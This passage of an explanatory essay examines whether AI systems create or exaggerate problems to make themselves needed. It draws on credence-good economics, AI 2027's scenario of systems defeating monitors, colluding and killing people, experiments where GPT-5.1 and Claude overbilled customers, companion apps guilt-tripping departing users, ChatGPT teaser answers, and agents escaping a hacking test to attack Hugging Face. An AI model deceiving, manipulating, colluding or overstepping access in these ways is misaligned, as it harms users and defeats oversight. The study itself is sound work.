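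By 2029 both countries have vast new arsenals, including swarms of insect-sized drones that can poison soldiers. The rivalry was real at the start, but the two AI systems exploited and probably exaggerated it, and each helped persuade its own side to build the weapons. The systems then propose to relieve the danger they helped create with a peace treaty, under which a single new system, Consensus-1, replaces them both. Its goals are a compromise between theirs. In 2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

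The three-part test fits this case less neatly than it fits Sable's plague. Agent-5 offers relief and intends the reliance that follows. But it is uncertain how much smaller the arms race would have been without the misaligned systems, since two frightened governments with obedient AI might also have rushed to build drones and missiles. It is easier to blame the systems for the fact that no one could tell either side that the other's AI did not intend to fight.

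Intelligence services could check Agent-5's claims about foreign weapons. The scenario partly addresses this in its notes, which say that Agent-5 might offer the military, among other things, a version of itself that analyses intelligence and pays more attention to each piece of data than human analysts can. If the generals accept, the system that warned them about China will also be reading the evidence for and against its warning, much as the hospital agent writes the record of its own repairs.

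Kokotajlo and colleagues say the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. Their other assumptions are much stronger. The story requires Agent-5 to defeat the systems monitoring it and design effective weapons within months. It also requires two AI systems in rival countries to make a secret deal and trust each other to keep it. Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest that the two could jointly design a successor to carry out the deal, but admit that this is impossible today. The notes to *AI 2027* also grant that Agent-4 might well care about people's wellbeing to some extent, which could lead to a very different ending.

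### The same stories without the engineered need

Yudkowsky and Soares say they could have left the plague out. They explain in *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* (If Anyone Builds It) that they wanted a plausible path that was especially slow and easy to understand. Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the story could have jumped from the opening of its first chapter to its last chapter, in which Sable becomes superintelligent.

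That version needs Sable to improve itself quickly. In the published version, it has to wait three years, and the plague protects it from competitors for most of that time. Without the plague, Sable would have to stay hidden while military laboratories it couldn't reach worked on rival systems. It might still win, but a rival could be finished first, or somebody might notice the stolen processors. Making people need it therefore matters much more to a system that improves slowly than to one that improves overnight, which would hardly benefit.

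Removing the weapons claim from *AI 2027* would change less. Agent-5 makes the claim after December 2027, which the scenario describes as probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of keeping control. By then, officials almost always accept its recommendations, and it has nearly complete control over OpenBrain's computing power. Without the claim, the military might have kept humans in the loop for longer and the robot factories might have grown more slowly, but Agent-5 was willing to wait.

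The real rivalry with China matters more to the plot than how Agent-5 uses it, because fear of falling behind was the main argument for keeping Agent-4 running. In the other ending, the committee faces the same rivalry but votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain brings in outside researchers, who question separate copies of Agent-4 and catch them telling contradictory lies. The company then shuts Agent-4 down before it can build Agent-5.

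## When people create the problems they are paid to solve

Sable and Agent-5 are fictional, but economists have measured how often people who sell help overstate the need for it. Most of this evidence is about unnecessary work, which corresponds to an AI exaggerating a problem. There is much less evidence about people who cause the problems they are paid to fix.

### Services that buyers take on trust

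A patient who agrees to a filling may never find out whether the tooth needed one, since it feels fine afterwards either way. Economists call this kind of service a credence good, a term Darby and Karni introduced in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973). Buyers can inspect a coat before paying for it and judge a meal by eating it, but they cannot tell whether a credence good was needed, even after receiving it.

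*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) describes three ways an expert can exploit a customer. Overtreatment means doing more than the customer needs, undertreatment means doing too little, and overcharging means billing for more than the expert did. In the paper's model, a customer has either a minor or a major problem and gets either a cheap or an expensive repair. The customer is satisfied in three of the four possible combinations. Only someone who needed the expensive repair and got the cheap one discovers that anything is wrong.

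The hospital's network agent could hide even that for a while by restarting a frozen server instead of repairing it, since the server would work until it froze again.

### When an expert has reason to be honest

Dulleck and Kerschbamer's main result is more optimistic than one might expect. They prove that prices alone can make experts honest, at no extra cost, if three conditions hold:

1. All customers are equally likely to have the major problem and value a repair equally.
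2. Once an expert has made a diagnosis, the customer stays with that expert for the repair.
3. Either the customer can see and prove which repair the expert did, or the expert is liable for a repair that is too small to work.

Suppose a small repair costs a mechanic €50 and a large one €300, one customer in five needs the large one, and customers can see which they get. If the mechanic charges €100 and €400, he makes €50 on a small repair and €100 on a large one, so he sells everybody the large one. Customers who know his costs can work this out and expect to pay €400. If he charges €250 and €500, he makes €200 either way and gains nothing by lying. Customers then pay €300 on average, and he earns twice as much as before, because he no longer does large repairs that customers don't need.

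If customers can't see which repair they get, the mechanic will always bill for the large one, so there is effectively one price. He then makes the most money by doing the cheapest repair that works, and liability stops him from doing less.

The proof assumes that customers know what each repair costs the expert, which Dulleck and Kerschbamer call a very strong assumption. It also assumes that an expert who earns the same either way will choose to be honest, and that every expert can serve any number of customers. When they relax the three main conditions one at a time, many of the known kinds of fraud and waste reappear.

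If a hospital pays its network supplier per outage, the supplier earns money only when the network fails. This badly violates the pricing rule, which calls for equal margins whether the network fails or runs. A flat yearly fee would come closer to meeting it.

### Taxis in Athens

Almost any taxi driver can find an address, so a long detour is hard to excuse as an honest mistake. *Don’t get taken for a ride* (Balafoutas, 2013) describes an experiment in which five undercover passengers took 348 rides on 16 routes. In groups of three, they took separate taxis to the same destination. One passenger gave only the destination, in Greek. Another added that he didn't know the city. The third said the same in English, which suggested that he didn't know the national fare rules either.

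In *What Drives Taxi Drivers?* (2013), Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues found that drivers hardly ever took detours with passengers who seemed local. Detours were about twice as long on average for foreigners and for Greek speakers who seemed to be from out of town. About 20 per cent of foreigners paid more than the correct fare for the distance, compared with about 5 per cent of Greek speakers. Passengers' apparent income seemed to make no difference.

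The drivers had a clear motive to take detours. In an earlier version of the paper, Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues (2011) estimated that a driver earned about €0.37 per minute on a detour, after fuel, against €0.16 in a traffic jam. Drivers kept the fares they collected, because those who leased their taxis paid a fixed sum per shift. Even so, most drivers took a reasonable route and charged the right fare.

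### Dentists in Zurich

For *Health Services as Credence Goods*, Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2017) sent one healthy-looking young man to 180 randomly chosen dentists in the canton of Zurich. He showed every dentist the same X-ray. He had a very slight patch of decay, confined to the enamel. Swiss guidelines advise against filling such a patch, and four dentists who helped design the experiment independently agreed that he needed no treatment.

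Fifty of the 180, or 28 per cent, recommended at least one filling. They each proposed between one and six fillings, and together they named 13 different teeth. The average estimate for the unnecessary work was 535 Swiss francs, about $550 at the time.

Dentists with free time recommended more unnecessary treatment. Each extra day a patient had to wait for an appointment lowered the chance of an unnecessary recommendation by more than one percentage point. Neither the number of other dentists nearby nor the practice's general price level made a significant difference. Gottschalk and colleagues infer that a dentist with an empty chair gains from almost any treatment that brings in more than it costs.

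The results have other possible explanations. The researchers could not assign waiting times at random, and a poor dentist might have both fewer patients and worse judgement. The 13 teeth could reflect either carelessness or greed, although the four advisers thought the case was almost effortless to diagnose. The 28 per cent figure is therefore good evidence of how often dentists recommended unnecessary fillings to this patient, but weaker evidence of how often they did so knowingly.

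### Computers in Austria and Germany

*Insurance causes costs of services to rise* (2016), a University of Cologne press release, describes an experiment in which Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter took identical computers to 61 Austrian repair shops. The only fault in each computer was one the researchers had planted, a destroyed memory module that normally takes no more than half an hour to replace. Some customers said they would pay for the repair themselves, and others mentioned that insurance would cover it.

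Repairs cost an average of €70.17 without insurance and €128.68 with it. In five cases, shops did useless extra repairs for insured customers, with bills averaging about €200. But 70 per cent of the extra cost came from longer working times. Among the 27 shops that listed their working time, the average was 33 minutes for uninsured customers and 61 minutes for insured ones. The uninsured customers knew no more about computers than the insured ones. The shops apparently charged insured customers more because they expected less resistance. When the researchers asked 15 shops to explain the higher bills, most chose the answer that insured customers care less about the cost.

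A customer who suggests a diagnosis to a repair shop may end up paying more. Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2023), in *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices*, tested this in Germany by loosening the memory modules in working laptops, a fault that could be fixed by pushing them back into place. Some customers passed on a guess that they had supposedly found online. A vague but correct guess hardly lowered the average price, while a wrong guess raised it substantially. Since customers can't tell whether a guess is right, they do better on average not to mention it. In another German experiment, Bindra, Kerschbamer and colleagues found that telling a shop about a second opinion did not lower the price or improve the chance of a successful repair.

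Other customers' experience was more useful. Shops with better online ratings charged less for the same repair, even though most reviewers were judging things such as friendliness. This was true only of ratings that the review site Yelp considered reliable. Among ratings Yelp did not recommend, shops with better scores charged more.

### From unnecessary work to causing the damage

These experiments test whether sellers exaggerate problems or pad bills. In each one, the researchers chose the passenger's destination, the state of the tooth or the fault in the computer beforehand, so they could not have detected a shop that breaks people's laptops to bring in repair work. The results therefore don't show how often sellers create the problems that bring customers to them.

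Unnecessary treatment can cause damage too. Gottschalk and colleagues note that a needless filling can raise the risk of later decay, so a dentist who recommends one may create more dental work. But the fee for the first filling is enough to explain the recommendation. The later decay would be a manufactured problem only if the dentist recommended the filling partly in the hope of treating that decay.

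Some firefighters have started fires and then helped to put them out. The usual explanations are excitement, a wish to be seen as a hero, or boredom at a quiet station. A firefighter who only wants excitement is like the office robot that tips over bins, because he makes work for himself but gains nothing when the public relies more on the fire service. A firefighter who is paid for each call-out does gain from that reliance, so his fires would be manufactured problems in the full sense.

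Carers sometimes invent, exaggerate or cause illness in someone they look after, most often a child. Doctors call this factitious disorder imposed on another, formerly Munchausen syndrome by proxy. The carer typically seems devoted and gains sympathy and attention from medical staff. Because the carer also reports the symptoms, the diagnosis depends partly on the person causing the trouble.

There is no sound estimate of how common either of these is. Convictions and confirmed diagnoses leave out everyone who was never caught, and researchers can't send undercover children to carers the way the Zurich team sent a patient to dentists. The known cases prove that people do this, but they don't provide a rate to compare with the 28 per cent from Zurich.

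Protection rackets don't need secrecy. A shopkeeper who pays a gang usually knows where the danger comes from, but he pays because the gang can hurt him and he has nobody better to turn to. In *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985), the sociologist Charles Tilly described a racketeer as someone who both creates a danger and sells protection against it, and a legitimate protector as someone who sells protection against a danger he has little control over. Tilly argued that European governments had often been closer to racketeers, since they taxed their subjects for protection against wars they had helped cause.

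### Why rescue earns more credit than prevention

People can gain from emergencies they didn't cause, because rescuers get more credit than people who prevent trouble. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared American election results with government spending on disasters. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief but not for spending on preparation. A government that wants votes therefore has a reason to spend too little on preparation, even if it doesn't want disasters to happen.

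The voters may be acting reasonably. Relief is public, arrives when people are paying attention, and shows that the government can act. Successful preparation leaves a town looking as it did before, so a voter can't easily tell whether a flood wall prevented a disaster or no serious flood came.

Companies have a similar difficulty, which Nelson Repenning and John Sterman described in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (2001). A team that is behind schedule can either work harder or take time to improve how it works. Working harder produces results sooner, so the team puts off improvement, and its equipment and methods get worse. It then has more emergencies, which leave even less time for improvement. Managers praise people who work through the night to save a project, which teaches everyone else that this is how to get noticed.

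If that company promotes people for handling emergencies, it will gradually fill its senior posts with people who are good at handling them, including some who let them develop, even if nobody is dishonest. The hospital's count of resolved outages works the same way.

### Managers who make themselves costly to replace

A manager can become hard to remove without any emergency. In *Management Entrenchment* (1989), the economists Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny analysed investments that are worth more under the present manager than under anyone else. A chief executive might move a company into a business he understands unusually well, or rely on informal agreements that only he can maintain. Shareholders would lose some of the value of those investments if they replaced him, so he can ask for more pay or perform somewhat worse before replacing him is worthwhile.

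Suppose one project would earn a company 100 under any competent manager, and another would earn 95 under the current manager but only 60 under a successor. Shareholders would prefer the first. The manager may prefer the second, because replacing him would then cost the company 35, while keeping him lowers profits by only 5. The second project does make money, so he can defend it sincerely.

When a manager chooses projects that make him expensive to replace, the result is close to debilitation, the form of manufactured dependence in which a system weakens the alternatives. This is harder to condemn than arson because every specialist builds up knowledge that a successor would lack, and a company that punished this would get rid of its best people. The problem is manufactured only if the manager chose the worse project because replacing him would then cost more. An AI agent that arranged a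 network in a way only it understood would raise the same doubt about its motive, since the arrangement might also be the fastest one.

### A poison and its antidote

Bacteria provide an example that involves no intent. Many carry plasmids, small rings of DNA separate from the main chromosome. A cell copies its plasmids and normally passes some to each daughter cell when it divides, but occasionally a daughter gets none. That daughter saves the energy needed to copy the plasmid, so its descendants may grow faster than their relatives and eventually crowd them out.

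Some plasmids carry one gene for a toxin and another for its antidote, which breaks down faster than the toxin. A cell with the plasmid keeps making both and is unharmed. A daughter cell without the plasmid inherits some of both but can't make more antidote. When the antidote runs out, the remaining toxin kills the cell or stops it growing.

Killing the daughter cell that lacks the plasmid benefits the plasmid because the dead cell no longer competes for food with cells that still carry copies. Over many generations, plasmids with the two genes can therefore become more common than plasmids without them, even though the genes do nothing useful for the bacterium.

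This meets all three parts of the test for a manufactured problem. The cell would not be in danger without the plasmid, the plasmid supplies the relief, and the two genes persist because the cell relies on that relief. It is a clearer case than Critch and Russell's ants and acacia trees, because the poison and the antidote come from the same piece of DNA.

Selection can therefore produce the pattern without planning, as long as variants exist and those that make themselves needed are more likely to last. Training could produce the same pattern in an AI system if its score depended on being needed.

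### Do the same conditions hold for AI systems?

People have the best opportunity to invent or cause a problem when they both diagnose and treat it, the client can't check their work, they are unlikely to be exposed, and the rescue is visible. Few of the cases here meet all four conditions. For example, a gang doesn't need secrecy, and a taxi ride involves no visible rescue.

The same AI agent often both diagnoses a problem and treats it, because handing it to another system takes time. But this is a design choice, and a hospital could give the two jobs to separate systems.

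Many users probably can't check the work either, including people who ask a chatbot for medical or legal advice. The results with the German laptops suggest that a little knowledge may not help much. But a supplier can test an agent far more easily than researchers can test a profession. The Zurich team sent more than 6,000 emails to find a suitable patient, who then had to visit 180 practices. A supplier could show an agent thousands of healthy simulated networks and count how often it reports a fault. This would work less well if the agent could recognise the test and behave better during it.

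An Athens taxi driver will probably never see the tourist again, but a supplier deals with the same hospitals every year. Exposure is therefore a greater threat to the supplier, which gives it a strong reason to look for the problem. The threat may not restrain the agent itself, because a habit learned in training doesn't change in response to a danger that never came up there.

Whether a rescue is visible depends on what the client measures, and a hospital that counts repairs makes every one of them visible.

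The biggest difference is who benefits from the extra work. The Athens drivers kept the extra fare, and Balafoutas and colleagues pointed out that mechanics and doctors on a fixed wage have less direct reason to cheat. An AI agent doesn't receive the hospital's money. It resembles the taxi driver only if its training rewarded extra work or if it has some goal that a renewed contract would serve. An agent nearly always has spare time, but unlike a dentist with an empty chair, it loses nothing by being idle unless its score rises with each job.

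The rates at which people exaggerate problems also can't be applied to AI systems. In Zurich, 130 of the 180 dentists recommended no filling, so the patient's risk depended on which dentist he visited. If a thousand hospitals used the same model to run their networks, it would probably exaggerate faults in nearly all of them or in almost none.

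## Do present AI systems exaggerate the need for their help?

Every copy of an AI model has the same weights, so researchers can learn something about all of them by putting one in the position of the dentist or the mechanic. Erlei and Meub (2026) did this with GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from November 2025, in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*. In their simulated markets, four copies of the model sold treatments to four other copies acting as customers.

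### Language models as experts

Each customer was equally likely to have a small or a big problem, and only the experts knew which. A cheap treatment cost the expert 2 and solved only small problems, while an expensive treatment cost 6 and solved both kinds. A customer gained 10 if the treatment worked and paid the expert's price either way. A customer who stayed out of the market received 1.6. The experts posted a price for each treatment in advance, and in the basic version they could give the cheap treatment and bill for the expensive one.

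In single-round games, GPT-5.1 chose every time to give the cheap treatment and bill for the expensive one, both when it was instructed to maximise its own payoff and when it was given no objective. With no objective, it set prices that averaged about 5 for the cheap treatment and 8 for the expensive one. Curing a small problem would have earned it 3 if it billed honestly and 6 if it billed for the expensive treatment. Such overbilling is a form of exaggeration, because the customer pays for a bigger problem than they had. A customer with a big problem would have paid 8 and still had the problem. No customers were actually cheated, because they all stayed away at these prices and the researchers had collected GPT-5.1's decisions in advance.

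When given no objective or a selfish one, the model never gave the expensive treatment to a customer who didn't need it. This isn't evidence of restraint, because an expert that can charge 8 for either treatment earns 4 less by providing the expensive one.

The model did give unnecessary treatment when it was told to care only about fairness between itself and the customer. It was mostly honest, but it gave some customers with small problems the expensive treatment. Its average prices were 4 for the cheap treatment and 8 for the expensive one. At those prices, treating a small problem honestly leaves the customer with 6 and the model with 2, while the unnecessary treatment leaves each with 2, so the payoffs become equal only because the customer loses. When told to maximise the total payoff of both sides, the model hardly cheated, though it set its prices so low that it lost money.

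Erlei and Meub also ran markets of 16 rounds, in which the experts cut their prices and most customers began to buy. GPT-5.1 still planned to cheat nearly every time unless its instructions mentioned the customer's interests. Letting customers recognise experts from one round to the next made the model slightly more honest when it had no objective. When its objective was its own payoff, customers did much worse if they could recognise the experts. A group of four earned about $55 over the whole game, compared with $160 when the experts were anonymous. They would have earned $102 by never buying anything. These customers were also copies of GPT-5.1, and human customers might have stopped buying.

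### The same game with people

People cheat much less in this game. For *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, Erlei (2025) recruited about 300 Americans to play the experts in single-round games. Between 15 and 20 per cent overcharged, although roughly 30 per cent planned to cheat at least one of their four customers in some way. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, generally cheated when the rules allowed it, again whether or not it was told to maximise its own payoff.

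Erlei then let people decide whether to buy from Claude, which was instructed to maximise a human owner's earnings. Without any protective rules, between 44 and 50 per cent of customers bought, compared with 66 per cent when the experts were people. The owners still earned more than the human experts, so a seller can profit from a dishonest model even when it puts many customers off. In the version where Claude had only these instructions, each group of four owners earned 5.2 on average, compared with 3.2 for four human experts. The owners' customers earned 3.6, compared with 7.4 for the human experts' customers.

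These results also weaken Dulleck and Kerschbamer's proof, which looked reassuring in the case of mechanics. They assumed that an expert who earns the same margin on every repair will choose to be honest. In one of Erlei's conditions, customers could verify which treatment they got, and Claude charged 4 and 8 for the two treatments, earning a margin of 2 on each. It still gave the cheap treatment to customers with big problems, though it gained nothing by this. So a hospital that arranged equal margins for its supplier couldn't assume that the supplier's agent would diagnose faults honestly.

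Making experts responsible for solving the problem worked better. When copies of both models played the customers, they then bought every time, and nobody went untreated. The experts still mostly billed for the expensive treatment, but this had little effect for GPT-5.1, because it charged about 8 on average for either treatment when it had no objective.

People also did fairly well when they could choose the model's objective. Many of Erlei's human experts told their model to maximise the total payoff instead of their own. When customers could see the objective, they favoured these sellers over selfish models and human experts, but the gain in efficiency disappeared when the objective was hidden.

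The games differ from ordinary use. The instructions called the customers "Player B", told the model to pretend to be a participant and find a strategy, and stated in most versions that it had no legal duty to solve anyone's problem. A model might treat overcharging in such a game as a legitimate move, like bluffing in poker. The experiments also don't test whether a model tries to make itself needed, because an expert profited from the price of a treatment, and leaving a problem unsolved didn't bring it more work in the next round. The experiments do show that, to make money, two capable models would misstate what a customer needed without any explicit instruction to be selfish, and that one sentence about whose payoff matters could largely stop this.

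### Training on sales and votes

Training can make a model exaggerate even when its instructions tell it to be truthful. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small, openly available models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience of 20 invented characters played by GPT-4o mini. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for politicians and social media posts about news stories. For each item, a model wrote competing messages, the characters chose between them, and training made the model more likely to write messages like the winner. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the characters' comments. GPT-4o then checked messages about new items for harmful content.

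| Share of messages with harmful content, in per cent | Qwen before | Qwen after text feedback | Llama before | Llama after text feedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Encouragement of harmful behaviour in posts | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |
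| Disinformation in posts | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |

Most of the changes are small. The best-known figure from the sales test is a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing. This is Llama's increase from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent, or about three more misleading pitches in every thousand. In their abstract, El and Zou pair this figure with a 6.3 per cent gain in sales, but the two numbers come from different training methods. The method that produced the sales gain raised misrepresentation by only 5.7 per cent.

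In the social media results, disinformation nearly tripled in Qwen's posts but fell by more than a quarter in Llama's. Oddly, Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading even though training hardly improved their success. But the gains in persuasion extended beyond simulated customers to real people. When El and Zou showed people pairs of Llama's pitches, the people preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons.

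Few of the examples involve an exaggerated need. In one that doesn't, the trained model claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. That overstates the product's quality, but not the buyer's need for it. The campaign statements come closer to exaggerating a need. Before training, a model described one candidate as a "powerful defender of our Constitution". After training, it wrote that the candidate was running to oppose "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution", which presents voters with a threat and the candidate as their protection from it.

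In this case, the candidate gains from the exaggerated threat. The model has no continuing role, though its training favoured messages that won. The experiment therefore supports a limited version of the worry about learned behaviour. A model scored on persuading people can learn, without being asked, to exaggerate a danger that its client promises to deal with.

### Companion apps that object to a goodbye

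Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, and they usually make money from subscriptions, purchases or advertising, which all bring in more when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six of these apps respond when a user says goodbye, using 200 responses from each. GPT-4o wrote the user's side of the conversation, and after four exchanges the researchers sent a goodbye drawn at random from a list, although the abstract refers to real farewells.

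The researchers classed a response as manipulative if, for example, it made the user feel guilty, hinted at something they would miss, or ignored the goodbye. Manipulative responses made up 59 per cent of the total for PolyBuzz, 57 per cent for Talkie, 31 per cent for Replika, 26.5 per cent for Character.ai and 13.5 per cent for Chai. The sixth app, a wellness product called Flourish, produced none. The widely quoted average of 37 per cent excludes Flourish; including it lowers the average to 31 per cent.

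De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat with a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. After a plain, friendly reply, participants stayed for another 16 seconds and sent 0.2 messages on average. When the chatbot instead said it wanted to add one more thing before they left, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The other four tactics, including a line in which the chatbot pretended to grab the user's arm, also kept people chatting longer but had smaller effects.

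Curiosity explained most of the effect of the unfinished remark, and anger explained some of the extra messages in general, but enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In about three-quarters of the continued conversations that the researchers read, the person said again that they wanted to leave. Many were being polite, such as one participant who told the chatbot to take care of itself.

It is debatable whether any of this inflates a need. When the chatbot says "I exist solely for you, remember?", it invents a need of its own and asks the user to meet it, which is nearly the reverse of the hospital agent's scheme. The hint about one more thing does create a small need for information that only the chatbot can supply. Most of the other tactics just make leaving awkward. They could contribute to dependence over many months, but an experiment with a single conversation can't show that.

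The audit also doesn't establish why the apps behave this way. Developers might have instructed them to keep users talking, or the habit might have come from training on long conversations. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers chatted with popular characters, and a character whose creator wrote it as a jealous lover will presumably object when someone leaves. The audit found no such behavior in Flourish, which shows that a companion app can let users leave without objecting. Whatever the cause, the company stands to gain from the extra time people spend, though perhaps not for long, because in a later experiment by the same team, the tactics also made people more inclined to abandon the app and speak badly of it.

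### Teasers and withheld answers

General-purpose chatbots have less obvious ways of keeping people in a conversation. On 3 March 2026, OpenAI updated the most-used model in ChatGPT. The launch announcement, *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), lists fewer "unnecessary dead ends" among the improvements and says the update reflects user feedback. Within days, users complained that answers ended with bait.

One user asked ChatGPT about a wolf cut, a shaggy, layered haircut. According to MediaCat UK's *ChatGPT ramps up Chatbait*, the answer ended by mentioning "one very specific mistake stylists make" that could ruin the cut, especially for the user's type of hair, but didn't name the mistake. Večernji list's *Hrvat otkrio neobičnu promjenu na ChatGPT-u* describes a Croatian user who asked for a chicken stew recipe and how long the stew would keep in the fridge. ChatGPT answered in detail, then offered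 a trick that cooks use to make the stew last another day. When the user accepted, it offered another tip, which it said few people know, for making the stew taste much better.

The haircut teaser comes close to a manufactured problem. The user probably wasn't worried about a stylist's mistake until ChatGPT mentioned one and offered to relieve the worry. If stylists do make this mistake, the teaser is a true warning that leaves out the useful part, but if ChatGPT wasn't referring to any particular mistake, it made the problem up. In the stew conversation, the user had asked how long the food would keep, so the trick for making it last belonged in the first answer. Holding it back prolonged a very small problem. The tip about taste only encouraged the user to continue the conversation.

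*The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) similarly separates manipulative responses that steer people towards longer, repeated or unintended use from those that distort what people believe. A teaser that invents a danger does both. An offer such as "I can also turn this into a shopping list" is not worrying in either respect, because it is clear what the user would get.

Večernji list calls the teasers a deliberate feature and notes that they coincided with a trial of advertising in ChatGPT, which would make longer conversations more valuable. It gives no source for the claim that anyone at OpenAI intended them. Training could have produced them by accident, as it did with another of ChatGPT's habits. *Why goblins and gremlins suddenly showed up in ChatGPT replies* (Arora, 2026) describes how OpenAI traced a 175 per cent rise in mentions of goblins to an optional "Nerdy"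 personality, for which playful references to creatures had earned slightly better feedback in training. The habit spread to conversations outside that setting, and traces remained in later versions even after OpenAI removed the personality and adjusted the training.

Teasers could have spread in the same way if training treated a user's reply as a sign of a good answer, because people often reply to them. This is only a guess about how OpenAI trained the model. If it is right, teasers would partly meet the third condition for a manufactured problem, since they would exist because they lead people to use the model more. The stakes would still be tiny, since someone who replies to a teaser loses a minute and can easily stop.

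OpenAI reacted quickly, releasing an update in mid-March to reduce what it called "teaser-style phrasing", which TechRound illustrates with openings such as "You'll never believe…". TechRadar's *ChatGPT* page attributes the change to a user backlash. Večernji list reports that some users had already stopped the teasers by adding a standing instruction against them. In May OpenAI began replacing the model with GPT-5.5 Instant. Nicolas (2026), in *ChatGPT*, reports that the new model is meant to ask fewer follow-up questions. The complaints came from people who noticed the teasers and posted about them, so they don't show how many answers ended this way or how much the update helped.

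A standard test would give a better idea of how common such behaviour is. *DarkBench* (2025) contains 660 prompts designed to provoke six categories of manipulative behaviour, including user retention, flattery and bias towards a brand. None of the categories covers inventing or exaggerating a user's problem, so a chatbot could do well on the test and still write the sentence about the haircut. Because the prompts are designed to provoke manipulation, a model's score also overstates how often ordinary users would encounter it. The published comparisons include GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have long since replaced.

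### False alarms in code

False alarms are a familiar problem in code review and security scanning, which resemble the hospital agent's job more closely than haircut advice does. In January 2026 the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, announced that they would stop paying cash rewards for security reports because people had sent them too many worthless ones, often written with AI. The people who submitted these reports exaggerated in the hope of collecting the money, but the models that supplied plausible descriptions of flaws gained nothing when maintainers spent time checking them.

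A scanner can also raise many false alarms without being biased towards finding work to do. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 pieces of code contain a flaw, and a scanner catches 9 of them but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 990. It will report nearly 60 flaws, about 50 of which don't exist. Its developer could make it report fewer, but it would then miss more real ones. A high rate of false alarms is therefore poor evidence of exaggeration unless the rate also depends on who would get the repair work.

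When a chatbot exaggerates a problem, it sometimes refers the person to somebody else for help. A chatbot that tells a person with an ordinary headache to see a doctor may be overstating the danger, but it isn't making that person need the chatbot more. Developers have good reasons to train this kind of caution, including the fear of a lawsuit, though it can waste people's time and money.

### What developers' own rules say

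Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents that describe how their models should behave. In the constitution it released in January 2026, Anthropic tells Claude not to flatter people or try to increase their engagement or reliance when this isn't in their real interest. Anthropic accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, and gives the example of someone who asks for code and doesn't want to learn how to write it. If a person turns to Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other support.

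In October 2025, OpenAI added a section to its Model Spec on users' ties to the people around them. The section discourages responses that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on ChatGPT.

When an AI exaggerates problems, the rules on honesty may matter more than the rules on reliance. Anthropic's constitution forbids Claude to create false impressions, including through true statements that emphasise some facts and leave out others. Claude would break this rule if it reported every fault that it alone can handle but left out the cheap repair that would end them. The constitution is newer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so that model's cheating in Erlei's markets doesn't test the current wording. It's also unclear whether the rule should fully apply to a game in which every player knows that the experts may lie.

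A written rule against flattery doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update it called "overly flattering or agreeable" (Fortune, 2025). The Model Spec already had a rule against flattery, the 32nd of 50 by Jones's count in *ChatGPT has been telling you what you wanted to hear*. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' ratings of answers, which weakened other rewards that had limited flattery. The company promised to be more open about known limitations and to involve users in testing.

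Flattery usually plays down people's need for help rather than exaggerating it. A flattering chatbot tells people that a business plan is brilliant when it has serious problems. Such praise may well bring users back, as Sharma and colleagues' findings on thumbs-up ratings suggest, without any need to alarm them. Rewarding a system for users' approval could therefore discourage it from exaggerating some problems, but not those that users like to hear are somebody else's fault.

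Public measurements of whether models follow the rules on reliance are still narrow. Sharma and colleagues rated how dependent users were in conversations with Claude, but a user can become dependent on a chatbot that follows every rule. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. Those tests concern users' growing attachment to ChatGPT, so they would probably miss an agent that reports a minor network fault as a near-collapse.

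## Could an AI system cause a real crisis, and has any done so to be needed?

To cause a problem, an AI system has to interfere with something people rely on, whereas a chatbot can exaggerate one using only words. In 2026, AI agents broke into computer systems whose owners had never given them access. Interfering would be easier for the hospital's agent, because the hospital has already put it in charge of the network.

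### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and had switched off some of its usual safeguards to do so. The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent has to use to extract a secret string of characters called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work separately and without internet access.

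Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, who work for the AI risk research organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days on OpenAI's premises reconstructing what a group of AI agents had done. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they report that about 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. On 10 July one agent found working login details exposed on the internet for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. By the next afternoon hundreds of agents were attacking the company, and about 700 took part in all.

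According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own code on 41 of the systems that process Hugging Face's data. They also gained the equivalent of administrator rights over one group of machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face locked out the last of the agents on 13 July. OpenAI didn't connect its agents to the attack until a week later.

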